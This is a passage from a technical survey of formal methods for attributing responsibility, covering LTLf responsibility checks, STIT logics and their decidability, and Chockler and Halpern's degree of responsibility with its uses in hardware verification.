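5. Require the environment to behave identically in both runs until the agent's choices first differ.
6. Combine these automata and search for a pair of runs that all of them accept.

If the search finds a pair, the agent is responsible, and the second run shows what the agent could have done instead. Suppose the robot never waters the plant, the day stays dry, and the bad outcome is that the plant gets no water. The search then quickly finds a second run in which the robot waters the plant in the morning.

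The second algorithm checks whether a strategy anticipates inexcusable responsibility. It has to compare what the agent could achieve in many environments, so looking for a pair of runs isn't enough.

1. Build deterministic automata, which have only one possible next state for each input, for the goal of avoiding φ and for the environment specification. Combine them into a game, again deleting transitions that would let the environment break its specification.
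2. Mark the states from which the agent can force the goal as *winning*. Mark the other states from which it can reach the goal with the environment's cooperation as *pending*.
3. Follow the agent's strategy through every state it can reach.
4. Report inexcusable responsibility if the strategy can miss the goal from a winning state, or has no chance of reaching it from a pending one.

If the goal is for the plant to get water exactly once, the algorithm reports inexcusable responsibility for a robot that always waters in the evening and never in the morning. No state before the evening's weather is winning, because it might rain or stay dry. After a rainy morning, the plant has had water once, and the state is pending because the goal can still be met if the robot doesn't water and the evening is dry. This robot waters anyway, which makes the goal impossible. The algorithm does not report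 inexcusable responsibility for a robot that waters in the evening only after a dry morning.

### What the checks cost

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* gives a separate bound for each part of the input.

| Question | Outcome formula | Environment specification | Agent's strategy | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active responsibility | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | not needed |
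| Passive, anticipated | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | not needed |
| Inexcusable, anticipated | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | not needed |
| Passive, from a history | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Inexcusable, from a history | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial | polynomial |

Synthesizing winning, dominant or best-effort strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete. Every check in the table has this complexity in the size of the environment specification, but only the two checks for inexcusability have it in the size of the outcome formula.

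The difference comes from the automata. For passive responsibility, the checker needs only one suitable pair of runs, so it can use nondeterministic automata for the outcome. These are at most exponentially larger than the formula, and the checker can generate their states during the search without storing them all. For inexcusable responsibility, it has to solve a game on a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

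No method can avoid this in the worst case, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can either bet on one coin toss or play a complicated game, and it bets. If it had a strategy that was certain to win the game, betting was inexcusable. If not, betting was reasonable, because the coin might land the right way in a case where the agent would lose the game. So a program that checks for excuses must decide whether the game has a winning strategy, which is the synthesis problem. The same holds after the agent has bet and lost, provided the checker follows the definition. If it used the theorem's test instead, the last row of the table would have the same bounds as the row for plain passive responsibility.

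The complexity in the environment specification is high in every row because the checker must solve another game to find out which moves leave the environment able to respect the specification. A more direct description of the environment can lower this complexity. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) reports that when the input is a planning domain, which describes the possible effects of each action, best-effort synthesis is only EXPTIME-complete in the environment.

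De Giacomo and colleagues show that attribution against a known environment strategy is decidable if the strategy is a finite-state machine, but they give no tight bound. For such a strategy, plain passive responsibility should be comparatively easy to check, since the checker only has to search the runs that the machine allows. Their work includes no implementation, but *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) notes that making an automaton deterministic, though exponential in the worst case, is often polynomial in practice.

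An agent can also use these results to choose a strategy. Computing a best-effort strategy has the same worst-case complexity as computing a winning one, and any best-effort strategy is winning if a winning strategy exists.

### Which excuses count

Holding the environment fixed improves on the ability-based treatment of the poisoned canteen. If E1 poisons the water and E2 leaves the canteen alone, E2 is no longer responsible for the traveller's death, because nothing E2 could have done would have saved the traveller. E1 is inexcusably responsible, because the traveller had a chance of surviving only if E1 left the water clean.

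If E2 empties the canteen, who is responsible depends on what investigators know. If they know only the history, E1 is responsible and E2 is not, because E2 might not have emptied the canteen if the water had been clean. If they also know that E2 would have emptied it in any case, neither is passively responsible, although both tried to kill the traveller.

The definition also makes it very easy to have an excuse. An agent that makes a single choice lacks one only if another action was certain to work and its own was not, or if its own was certain to fail and another had a chance. The medical adviser who picks a treatment with a 55% risk of death over one with a 10% risk therefore has an excuse, because there might be a patient who would survive the first treatment and die under the second, and the model does not record how unlikely that is. *Best-Effort Synthesis* acknowledges that two such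 strategies cannot be ranked without information about which environments matter more. Mu and Najib, by contrast, use probabilities and let agents weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur.

By De Giacomo and colleagues' definition, watering only in the morning is a best-effort strategy in the plant example, which excuses the robot. This is strange because, in the table of waterings, watering in the evening after a dry morning is right on every kind of day on which watering in the morning is right, and on one more, so it seems that it should dominate. The explanation is that their environment can react to the robot, so the weather might stay dry if the robot waters in the morning and turn to rain all day if it waits. A modeller cannot exclude this by adding "the weather ignores the robot" to the specification, because that claim compares two different runs and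 an LTLf formula describes one run at a time.

Tightening the specification in other ways can give an agent an excuse or take one away. Aminof and colleagues cite an example with three successively tighter specifications, in which a strategy is best-effort under the first and third but not the second. The specification represents what the agent knew when it chose, so a dispute about whether the agent has an excuse can turn into one about how someone wrote the model.

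### Other agents as part of the environment

A checker can apply the account to several agents by taking each in turn and treating all the others as its environment, but this misses the faults that agents share. Suppose two agents in matching pennies both want a match but show different sides of their coins. Each is passively responsible, because it would have matched the other's actual choice by choosing differently. Each also has an excuse, because choosing differently would have failed if the other had done the same. Together they could have guaranteed a match, but the definition provides no way to hold the pair responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the extension to several agents for future work.

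In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance extend active and plain passive responsibility to coalitions, but not the inexcusable kind. In their main example, two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink, and a waiter serves it. A guard could stop the drink but does nothing. If the waiter had not served it, the second killer would have done so a moment later.

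The two killers are passively responsible as a coalition, and the guard is on his own, because he could have intervened. The waiter is not, because the drink would have reached the victim without her. Karimian and colleagues therefore add a test of causal contribution. The killers and the waiter pass this test but the guard does not, so only the killers are passively responsible and also contributed causally.

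The waiter avoids passive responsibility only because the second killer had a backup plan, which he never needed. Without that plan, she would be passively responsible for the same act. A checker given only the history cannot distinguish the two cases. It needs just one environment strategy that fits the history, so it would classify her as responsible in both.

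## Responsible because one saw to it: STIT logics

When Montana's Board denies a petition, nobody is responsible under the ability-based definition, even though the Board's choice alone settles that the prisoner stays in prison. STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", are designed to express what a choice settles. In these logics, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its choice guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff started this line of work in the 1980s.

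### Choices as sets of histories

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) sets out the standard semantics. Time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a history is a complete path through the tree. An agent's choice usually narrows the future to a set of histories rather than a single one, because other agents are choosing too. The choices open to an agent at a moment partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice.

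In Bulling and Dastani's example, two drivers crash if both drive. We leave out the relative for now. There are four histories. Driver 1's choices are the rows of the table, and driver 2's are the columns.

| | Driver 2 waits | Driver 2 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 waits | no crash; each driver saw to it | no crash; driver 1 saw to it |
| Driver 1 drives | no crash; driver 2 saw to it | crash; neither driver saw to it |

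Three operators are enough to express these results. □φ means that φ is true in every history through the present moment, so it is settled. ◇φ means that φ is true in at least one. [i]φ means that φ is true in every history compatible with what agent i actually chooses, so [1]φ holds if φ is true in the whole of driver 1's row. By this last operator alone, everyone sees to it that 1 + 1 = 2. The *deliberative* operator excludes such cases by adding that φ was not settled:

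[i dstit: φ] = [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ

Each driver could have prevented the crash by waiting, so on the ability-based definition both are responsible, and the crash is a diffusion of responsibility. On the STIT definition, the two drivers together saw to the crash, but neither did so alone, because each row and each column has a cell without a crash. The crash is therefore a responsibility void on this definition.

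The semantics also requires agents to be independent, which means that every combination of their choices must be possible. In a STIT model, the relative therefore can't take away driver 2's option to drive by poisoning him at the moment driver 2 chooses. The modeller has to place the poisoning earlier.

Independence implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something. If driver 1's row guaranteed that driver 2 sees to φ, then φ would be true throughout every column that crosses the row. Every column does, so φ would be inevitable. A manager who gives an order therefore does not see to the employee's act as long as the employee can still refuse, however likely the employee is to obey.

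When all agents choose once and simultaneously, the deliberative operator can also express ability-based responsibility. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, credits Naumov and Tao with the formula:

φ ∧ [i dstit: ¬[i dstit: ¬φ]]

In words, φ happened, and the agent saw to it that it did not see to φ's absence. Driver 1 meets this condition in the crash, because by driving he saw to it that he did not guarantee safety, while waiting would have guaranteed it.

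### The decidability map

The table shows how hard satisfiability is for the main versions of the logic. Satisfiability is used to test general laws of responsibility. NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP. A solution to a NEXPTIME problem may be exponentially long, and a program can check it in exponential time.

| Version of the logic | Satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent, no time | NP-complete |
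| Two or more agents, operators for individuals only, no time | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Operators for groups that form a chain, each inside the next, no time | NP-complete |
| Operators for all groups, three or more agents, no time | undecidable |
| Operators for individuals only, with time | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Operators for all groups, three or more agents, with time | undecidable |

Balbiani and colleagues proved the results in the first two rows. For the upper bound, they take any model of a formula and merge all histories that agree on every part of the formula. A formula of length m has at most m parts, so at most 2^m histories remain, and the merged model still satisfies independence. A program can guess a model of this size and check it. For the lower bound, they observe that two-agent STIT is the same logic as S5×S5, a logic of grids in which one operator ranges over a row and the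 other over a column. Maarten Marx had already proved that satisfiability for S5×S5 is NEXPTIME-hard. With one agent there is only a partition, and a model of quadratic size is enough.

The same bounds hold for the deliberative operator. Its definition mentions φ twice, so replacing nested operators with their definitions can make a formula exponentially longer. Balbiani and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each part of the formula a short name and defining that name once.

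### Searching for proofs

Guessing an exponentially large model is impractical. Proof systems for the deliberative operator existed by 2006, but a search in them could run forever. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2019) gave a class of STIT logics its first proof search that always terminates and returns a counter-model when it finds no proof.

The search assumes that a formula is false in some history and follows the consequences, adding further histories when the rules require them. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the formula is a law. If a branch is complete and has no contradiction, it describes a counter-model. For example, [1]p → □p means that whatever agent 1 guarantees was inevitable. The search starts with a history in which agent 1 guarantees p and adds a second in which p is false. No rule puts the two histories in the same choice, so the search stops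 with a counter-model in which the agent has two choices and only one of them guarantees p.

Lyon and van Berkel give proof rules for any number of agents, and for agents with a limited number of choices, but their proof that proof search stops covers only one agent. The general case is harder because the rule for independence adds a history for a combination of choices, and each new history can be used in further combinations.

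### Why groups make the logic undecidable

The choice of a group J is the intersection of its members' choices, so [J]φ means that φ is true in every history compatible with all those choices. With three agents, the grid becomes a cube with one dimension for each agent. Fixing one agent's choice leaves a flat slice of the cube, and fixing two leaves a line.

From any point in the cube, every other point can be reached by moving within one agent's slice and then within another's. So [1][2]φ is equivalent to □φ, and nesting the operators of different individuals adds no expressive power. Because formulas can describe so little, individual STIT is decidable for any number of agents.

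Lines allow a formula to describe far more. Suppose fact A depends only on the choices of agents 1 and 2, and fact B only on those of 2 and 3. A formula with an operator for the pair {1, 3} can then express that, with the choices of 1 and 3 held fixed, some choice of agent 2 makes both A and B true. This condition is a relation between the choices of 1 and 3, composed from the relations that A and B express. Whether a set of requirements on composed relations can be met is a classic source of undecidable problems.

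Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, prove undecidability by translating from S5ⁿ, the logic of n-dimensional grids, in which each operator varies one coordinate and holds the others fixed. Satisfiability for S5ⁿ is undecidable from n = 3 on. The translation works as follows:

1. Replace the operator that varies coordinate i by the STIT operator for the group of everyone except i.
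2. Add the requirement that all agents together settle every atomic fact in the formula. Each combination of choices then behaves like a single point of the grid.
3. Test whether the result is satisfiable in group STIT. It is exactly when the original formula is satisfiable in S5ⁿ.

A program that decided group STIT for three agents would therefore also decide S5³, which is undecidable. Some later papers give the threshold as more than three agents, but the 2008 theorem covers three. The operators for groups that leave out one agent can also define nearly all the others, because [J∩K]φ is equivalent to [J][K]φ. With three agents, for example, "agent 1 guarantees φ" can be written as [{1,2}][{1,3}]φ.

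The same translation shows that group STIT has no finite axiomatisation with three or more agents, meaning that no finite list of axiom schemes yields all its laws by the two usual rules of inference. Ming Xu found a short list for individual STIT. It contains standard axioms for □ and for each agent's operator, a principle that agents guarantee whatever is settled, and a principle of independence.

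These troublesome operators express an ordinary idea about responsibility. If the agents other than i did not together guarantee φ, then i could have avoided φ given what the others actually did. This is the test behind passive responsibility, applied to a single moment. The usual "but for" question about one agent therefore needs an operator for the group of all the others.

Alternating-time temporal logic also has operators for groups, yet its satisfiability problem is only EXPTIME-complete. Herzig and Schwarzentruber explain that its basic operator combines three STIT operators: "possibly", "the group sees to it that" and "at the next moment". A formula can express what a group *can* do but not what it *is doing*, and it can't nest the three operators separately.

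### Fragments that can express "could have prevented"

The undecidability of group STIT depends on nesting its operators, and many claims about responsibility need very little nesting. *A logic for reasoning about counterfactual emotions* (Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2011) presents a decidable fragment that can define emotions such as regret. An agent regrets φ if it wanted φ to be false, knows that φ is true and knows that the others did not see to φ. Group operators in the fragment apply only to plain facts, not to other claims about agency. The fragment has a finite axiomatisation, and its satisfiability problem is NP-complete.

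It covers the main claims of this kind about a plain outcome χ and a group J:

- J saw to χ, which was not inevitable: [J]χ ∧ ¬□χ.
- J could have prevented χ, given what the others did: χ ∧ ¬[everyone outside J]χ.
- J could have prevented χ whatever the others did: χ ∧ ◇[J]¬χ.

The formula that Shi credits to Naumov and Tao is outside Lorini and Schwarzentruber's fragment because it nests one claim about agency in another, but the third formula here serves the same purpose. The fragment cannot express responsibility for someone else's responsibility, such as the Board's responsibility for putting the Governor in a position where he became responsible.

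The fragment also excludes "possibly" in front of a *negated* claim about agency. A designer needs this combination to ask whether a system can contain a void on the STIT reading: possibly, χ happens and no agent sees to it. *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) presents a second fragment that allows the combination, but its formulas may no longer deny that something is possible. For a fixed number of agents, this fragment is NP-complete too. If the number of agents can grow with the formula, it is in Σ3, the class of questions of the form "exists, for all, exists".

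Allowing both kinds of negation at once makes satisfiability undecidable again, even though the operators are nested at most two deep. Schwarzentruber and Semmling conclude that a small difference between fragments can determine whether they are decidable. They recommend SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical formulas, for the NP-complete fragments.

These fragments assume that the agents' choices together fix a single outcome. To allow for chance, Schwarzentruber and Semmling add an agent whose choices represent luck. The translation as printed adds this agent to every group, which cannot be right, because the group of all agents would then control luck too. The idea works if the groups are left unchanged, without the added agent.

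Restricting the groups can also restore decidability. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that satisfiability is NP-complete if the groups in the formula form a chain, such as a team inside a department inside a company. They conjecture that it becomes undecidable once there are three groups whose pairwise overlaps all differ from one another and from the groups themselves. Schwarzentruber continued the classification in *Complexity Results of STIT Fragments* (2012).

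### Adding time

The results so far concern a single moment. *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) adds the operators "next" and "until" and interprets the logic over concurrent game structures, which model checkers already use. A group sees to φ on a run if φ is true on every run that starts in the same state and in which the group's members take the same first actions. A group therefore does not see to a result that also depends on its later actions, even if it plans to take them.

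Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete when the logic has operators for individuals only. Boudou and Lorini extend CTL*, a standard logic of branching time with the same complexity, so adding individual agency does not make the worst case harder. Their algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite trees describing models of the formula, then tests whether it accepts any tree. The automaton can have doubly exponentially many states.

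With three or more agents, group operators make the temporal logic undecidable, even if each group has at most two members. The proof has to replace every atomic fact p with "p at the next moment", because in these models a choice can't change the present state and its effects appear one step later.

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds duties, which the definitions of responsibility in terms of power leave out. Its operator for agent i means that i ought to see to something, and can express a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until he repays the loan. The logic also has an operator for the group of all agents, which Boudou and Lorini's decidable version lacks. It remains decidable, and a rough upper bound on the memory needed to decide it is doubly exponential.

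### Checking a given system

Model checking is much easier than satisfiability, which is undecidable for three agents. For a single moment with finitely many histories, a program evaluates the formula from the inside out. To evaluate [J]φ, it sorts the histories into sets according to what the members of J choose, then checks whether φ is true throughout each set. This takes about one pass through the histories for each operator, whether J is one agent or several. Three agents with ten choices each give a thousand combinations, which a laptop can check immediately.

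For procedures with several steps, the first question is how to define "seeing to it". Shi considers games in which agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, and finds fault with two existing ways of extending the notion to these games.

The first depends on whether the agent followed a strategy that guaranteed the outcome. If the Board denies the petition, nobody can observe what the Governor would have done. A Governor who secretly meant to refuse would then be responsible for a plan he never carried out, which Shi compares to punishing thoughtcrime.

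The second, *achievement* seeing-to-it, picks out the agent whose move removed the last chance of a different outcome. But suppose a doctor leaves a patient at risk of dying for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The doctor's last move guaranteed the cure, but the patient might have died before then, so it is odd to say that the doctor made sure of the recovery.

Shi combines the second idea with a condition on power. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could force the outcome from the start, kept this power throughout, and made the move that removed the last alternative. The table applies this definition to the clemency procedure.

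| History | Could force the outcome throughout | Removed the last alternative | Saw to it, by Shi's definition | Could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies; prisoner stays | Board and Governor | Board | Board | nobody |
| Governor refuses; prisoner stays | Governor | Governor | Governor | Governor |
| Governor grants; prisoner goes free | nobody | Governor | nobody | Board and Governor |

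The first row matches the judgement that the Board kept the man in prison. The last row shows a drawback of requiring power from the start. If one person hands another a gun and the second shoots someone, the second person did not see to the death by this definition, because the first might have kept the gun. Under the ability-based definition, both the shooter and the person who supplied the gun are responsible. Shi proves that neither notion can be defined from the other in these games, unlike in games with one simultaneous move, so a checker needs both.

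To find the outcomes for which an agent a is responsible, a program can proceed as follows:

1. Mark all final outcomes in which φ is true.
2. Work back from these, as in the basic ATL algorithm, to mark the positions from which a can force φ.
3. Note the positions after which φ is certain.
4. Follow each path from the start. Agent a is responsible if every position on the path has a mark from step 1 or 2 and a made the move after which φ first became certain.

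Shi proves that the whole computation takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of positions in the game, even for nested claims such as the Board's responsibility for the Governor's responsibility. Shi's test for voids is therefore also polynomial. However, the game must be a finite tree, and unfolding a compact transition system into one can make it very large.

Boudou and Lorini leave model checking for temporal STIT over concurrent game structures to future work, but the standard method for CTL* also works here when the model's transitions are listed explicitly. Whether a group sees to φ on a run depends only on the first state and the group's first actions. For each combination of state and group actions, a program can check whether φ is true on every run that begins that way and label the matching transitions with the answer. Each check uses polynomial memory,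 so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard because it includes model checking for CTL*. The method works for groups of any size, including those for which satisfiability is undecidable.

A program can therefore establish who saw to an outcome in a given finite system, despite undecidability. Undecidability affects people who want to prove a law for all systems, or to have a program find a system that meets any requirement they can write down. Even then, a program can often succeed by searching for a proof of the law and, in parallel, for a finite system that violates it. If the law is valid, the first search eventually succeeds, because the semantics translates into first-order logic. If some finite system is a counterexample, the second search eventually finds one. Both run forever if the law fails only in infinite systems. Schwarzentruber and Semmling cite a formula with four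 atomic facts that is true only in infinite systems.

An engineer can rule out this last case by limiting the number of actions. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) translates group STIT with such a limit into a decidable logic. Four components with at most eight actions each have at most 4,096 combinations of actions at a given moment. A single atomic fact can be true or false in each combination, which gives up to 2^4096 possibilities, so a program would have to reason about them symbolically instead of trying them one by one.

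## Responsibility as the smallest change that would have mattered

When eleven people elect a candidate unanimously, no single voter guaranteed the result or could have prevented it. Under the definitions discussed so far, nobody is individually responsible, although the candidate won only because people voted for him. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, instead measure how far each vote was from being decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on an event, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If no set of changes would make the event decisive, its degree is 0.

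In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch to the opponent, making the result 6–5, before one more voter's switch could reverse it. Four would not have been enough, because the result would have been 7–4 and one more switch would only have made it 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed it alone, so k is 0 and their degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0.

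These degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous election and to 6 in the close one. Because they need not add up to 1, a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

The calculation assumes that we know all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. Suppose one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

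### Which changes count

Chockler and Halpern use causal models. A causal model consists of variables, such as the agents' actions, and equations that determine each variable's value from the other variables and background facts. We work out what would have happened under different circumstances by fixing some variables at new values and recomputing the rest.

In the standard test case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a cause under the simple "but for" test. Her throw becomes decisive if we suppose Billy did not throw. But the same argument with the names swapped would make Billy's throw a cause, even though his rock hit nothing.

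To solve this, the modeller adds variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, and Billy's hits only if Suzy's does not. The definition also requires the outcome to still occur under the supposed changes as long as the suspected cause stays in place, even if we reset other variables to their actual values. Billy's throw is decisive only if we suppose that Suzy did not throw. But if we then reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, "no", the bottle survives despite his throw, so his throw is not a cause.

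Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 in this model, because whether the bottle shatters depends on her throw once we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. Without the two extra variables, she and Billy would each have degree 1/2. The result therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

### Three definitions and their cost

Halpern and Pearl's original definition of a cause, published in 2001, requires that some set of changes makes the event decisive, and that the outcome still occurs under these changes, whichever of the remaining variables are reset. This has the form "exists, then for all", and Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 that deciding whether an event is a cause is Σ2-complete. If every variable has only two values, the problem is NP-complete. A suitable set of changes can then always be extended until resetting the remaining variables has no effect, so a program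 can guess the set and check it once.

Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the original definition of cause. A loads B's gun, but B does not shoot. C loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, with degree of responsibility 1/3, because the death would depend on it if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl's updated definition of 2005 also requires that the prisoner still die under any subset of these changes. If the only change is that C does not fire, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

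The update adds a second "for all", over the parts of the supposed changes. Two "for all"s in a row count as one, so the general problem for a single variable remains Σ2-complete. However, *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem is no longer easier for two-valued models. In the hardness proof, no variable influences any other, so the difficulty comes entirely from the new condition.

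Under the updated definition, a cause may consist of several variables, whereas a single variable is always enough under the original one. A checker then has to confirm that no smaller set would be enough, which is a Π2 question. The class D2 contains problems that combine one Σ2 question with one Π2 question in this way, and D1 is the corresponding class for NP and coNP.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the test. The new test changes only the suspected cause and may hold other variables at their actual values. Suzy's throw is a cause because, with "Billy's rock hits" held at "no", the bottle would have survived without it. If the suspected cause also keeps its actual value, holding other variables at theirs cannot change the outcome, so the second condition is always true. Both "for all"s therefore disappear, and the problem for a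 single variable is NP-complete.

| Definition | Is this variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? | Computing the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two-valued variables | NP-complete | causes are single variables | a few NP questions |
| Original, any variables | Σ2-complete | causes are single variables | a few Σ2 questions |
| Updated, two-valued or not | Σ2-complete | D2-complete | a few Σ2 questions for one variable, D2 for sets |
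| Modified | NP-complete | D1-complete | Halpern gives no bound |

A program can find the degree of responsibility by binary search. It tests whether the degree is at least some value and halves the remaining range each time, so the number of tests is proportional to the logarithm of the input size. About ten tests are enough for a thousand variables. Because the program looks for the smallest set and does not count sets, it avoids the counting problems of #P.

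In an election example that Halpern takes from Livengood, A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. Under the first two definitions, B's voters are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one of B's voters could have forced a tie by doing the same. That voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/9, almost as much as the 1/8 of someone who voted for A. The modified definition improves on this result, since any eight of A's supporters form a cause and B's voters are not part of any cause.

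The formula for degrees needs adjusting, though, because the modified definition has no supposed changes to count. One option is to divide 1 by the size of the smallest cause that includes the event. In the 11–0 election any six voters form a cause, so each voter's degree is again 1/6. With this adjustment, a few Σ2 questions are enough to compute a degree.

The modified definition can also be too narrow. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the second as a contributing cause. The other two definitions make the second company a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. Halpern suggests using degrees of blame for such cases. *Beyond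 But-for Test* (2026) applies the modified definition in another field, to explain why an argument is accepted in a network of arguments that attack one another.

### Finding the states that matter

Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman (2008), in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, brought degrees of responsibility into model checking. They start from a system that meets its specification and ask which states contribute to this. Engineers already used coverage checks, which flip one label, such as "grant", in one state and test whether the specification still holds. If the system has a backup, the specification still holds after the flip, so the check misses the state's contribution.

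In one example, every request must eventually lead to a grant. One request leads to three grants in a row, and flipping any one of them does not violate the requirement. If we first flip two, flipping the third does violate it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Another request leads to only one grant, which has degree 1. A grant that no request depends on has degree 0.

A state with degree 1 is a single point of failure. An engineer who wants at least two backups for everything can require that no state has a degree above 1/3. A degree of 1/100 suggests that the system is needlessly redundant or that the specification leaves something out.

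To compute the degrees, Chockler and colleagues combine the system and the specification into a Boolean circuit with the labels as inputs. Finding an exact degree takes a few queries to an NP oracle, but engineers mostly need to know whether the degree reaches a threshold. To test whether a label has degree at least 1/3, a program can try flipping every set of at most two other labels. With a thousand labels, there are about half a million such sets, and each is quick to check.

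Their test leaves out the step of resetting other variables, and they present it as valid for all two-valued models. In the rock-throwing model, leaving out this step would make Billy a cause again. The omission is safe for labels, because flipping one label does not change another.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a further use at Intel, where engineers verify large circuits by leaving most values unknown and filling in only those they need. A program that chose these values by their approximate degree of responsibility did better than manual selection. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses actual causality to measure how important each input of a Boolean function is, and compares explanation tools against that measure.

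### Explaining a counterexample

When a design violates its specification, a similar test can show an engineer where to look. *Explaining counterexamples using causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool for this, which became part of IBM's hardware verification platform RuleBase. The tool takes a failing run and treats each signal's value in each clock cycle as a variable. As Baier and colleagues describe the test, a value is a cause if the run still fails after some set of other values is flipped, but no longer fails when this value is flipped too. The tool marks the causes with red dots on a diagram of the run.

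Suppose every request needs an acknowledgement one cycle later. The only request comes in cycle 3, and no acknowledgement follows. The request in cycle 3 and the missing acknowledgement in cycle 4 are both causes, because changing either would repair the run. The missing acknowledgement in cycle 5 should not be a cause, since there was no request in cycle 4. But the original definition makes it a cause with degree 1/3, because if we add both a request and an acknowledgement in cycle 4, the failure depends on the missing acknowledgement in cycle 5.

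The updated definition excludes this case, because the added acknowledgement alone would have repaired the run. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues write that this definition gives more intuitive results when engineers look for the causes of a failure.

Computing the exact set of causes takes too long for an interactive tool, so RuleBase approximates it in one pass over the run. Chockler reports that the approximation matches the exact set in all but contrived examples and that engineers use the tool extensively. Because RuleBase needs only the run and the specification, its running time does not depend on the size of the design, but it also cannot show which component produced the signal values that broke the specification. Finding the responsible component still requires tracing those values back through the design. In protocol verification, causal tests identify the responsible parties directly.

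### Only the smallest set counts

The main objection to the measure is that it uses only the smallest set of changes that makes an event decisive. Baier and colleagues point out that it does not account for the number of such sets. An agent that could become decisive in many ways depends less on what the others do, so it arguably has more influence.

Suppose a committee adopts a harmful proposal if at least two of Ann, Ben and Cal support it, or if Ann and Dee both do. All four support it. Ann's vote becomes decisive if either Ben or Cal alone changes sides. Ben's becomes decisive after a single change only if Ann is the one who changes sides. Ann and Ben both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change is enough to make either vote decisive. If larger sets of changes are also counted, five sets make Ann's vote decisive and only three make Ben's decisive. Chockler, Halpern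 and Kupferman use the same rule as an example but wrongly give Ann's degree as 1/3.

Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) raise the same objection in *Responsibility and verification*. They use the Shapley value instead, which distinguishes between components of a test server that a smallest-set measure would rank equally.

Chockler and Halpern wrote that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility. An engineer who wants to know how many simultaneous failures a system can survive needs the smallest set of failures that would bring it down. But they acknowledged that a more refined measure may be useful for sharing out responsibility among people. Their measure assigns degree 1 to someone who elects a candidate by 1–0, and also to each of the hundred people who elect one by 100–99. Halpern was already working with Gilboa on a measure based on the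 Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

They also acknowledged a conflict with the law. When two rocks hit a bottle at once, each thrower has degree 1/2 if either rock alone would have broken it, and degree 1 if breaking it took both. A wrongdoer can therefore halve her degree by bringing along an accomplice she does not need, but American tort law does not normally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the harm.

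Chockler and Halpern proposed weights for cases where contributions differ in size, but their example does not work. One person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, another leaves 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and suggest that weights would assign more to the first. But removing either pile would have saved the porch, so both have degree 1, with or without weights. Weights matter only when something else must change before a contribution becomes decisive. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

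Some evidence also suggests that the measure matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility than either a simple "but for" test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right answer. Neither alternative counts all the sets of changes that would make a player decisive, so the comparison does not answer the objection.

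## Responsibility as a share of power

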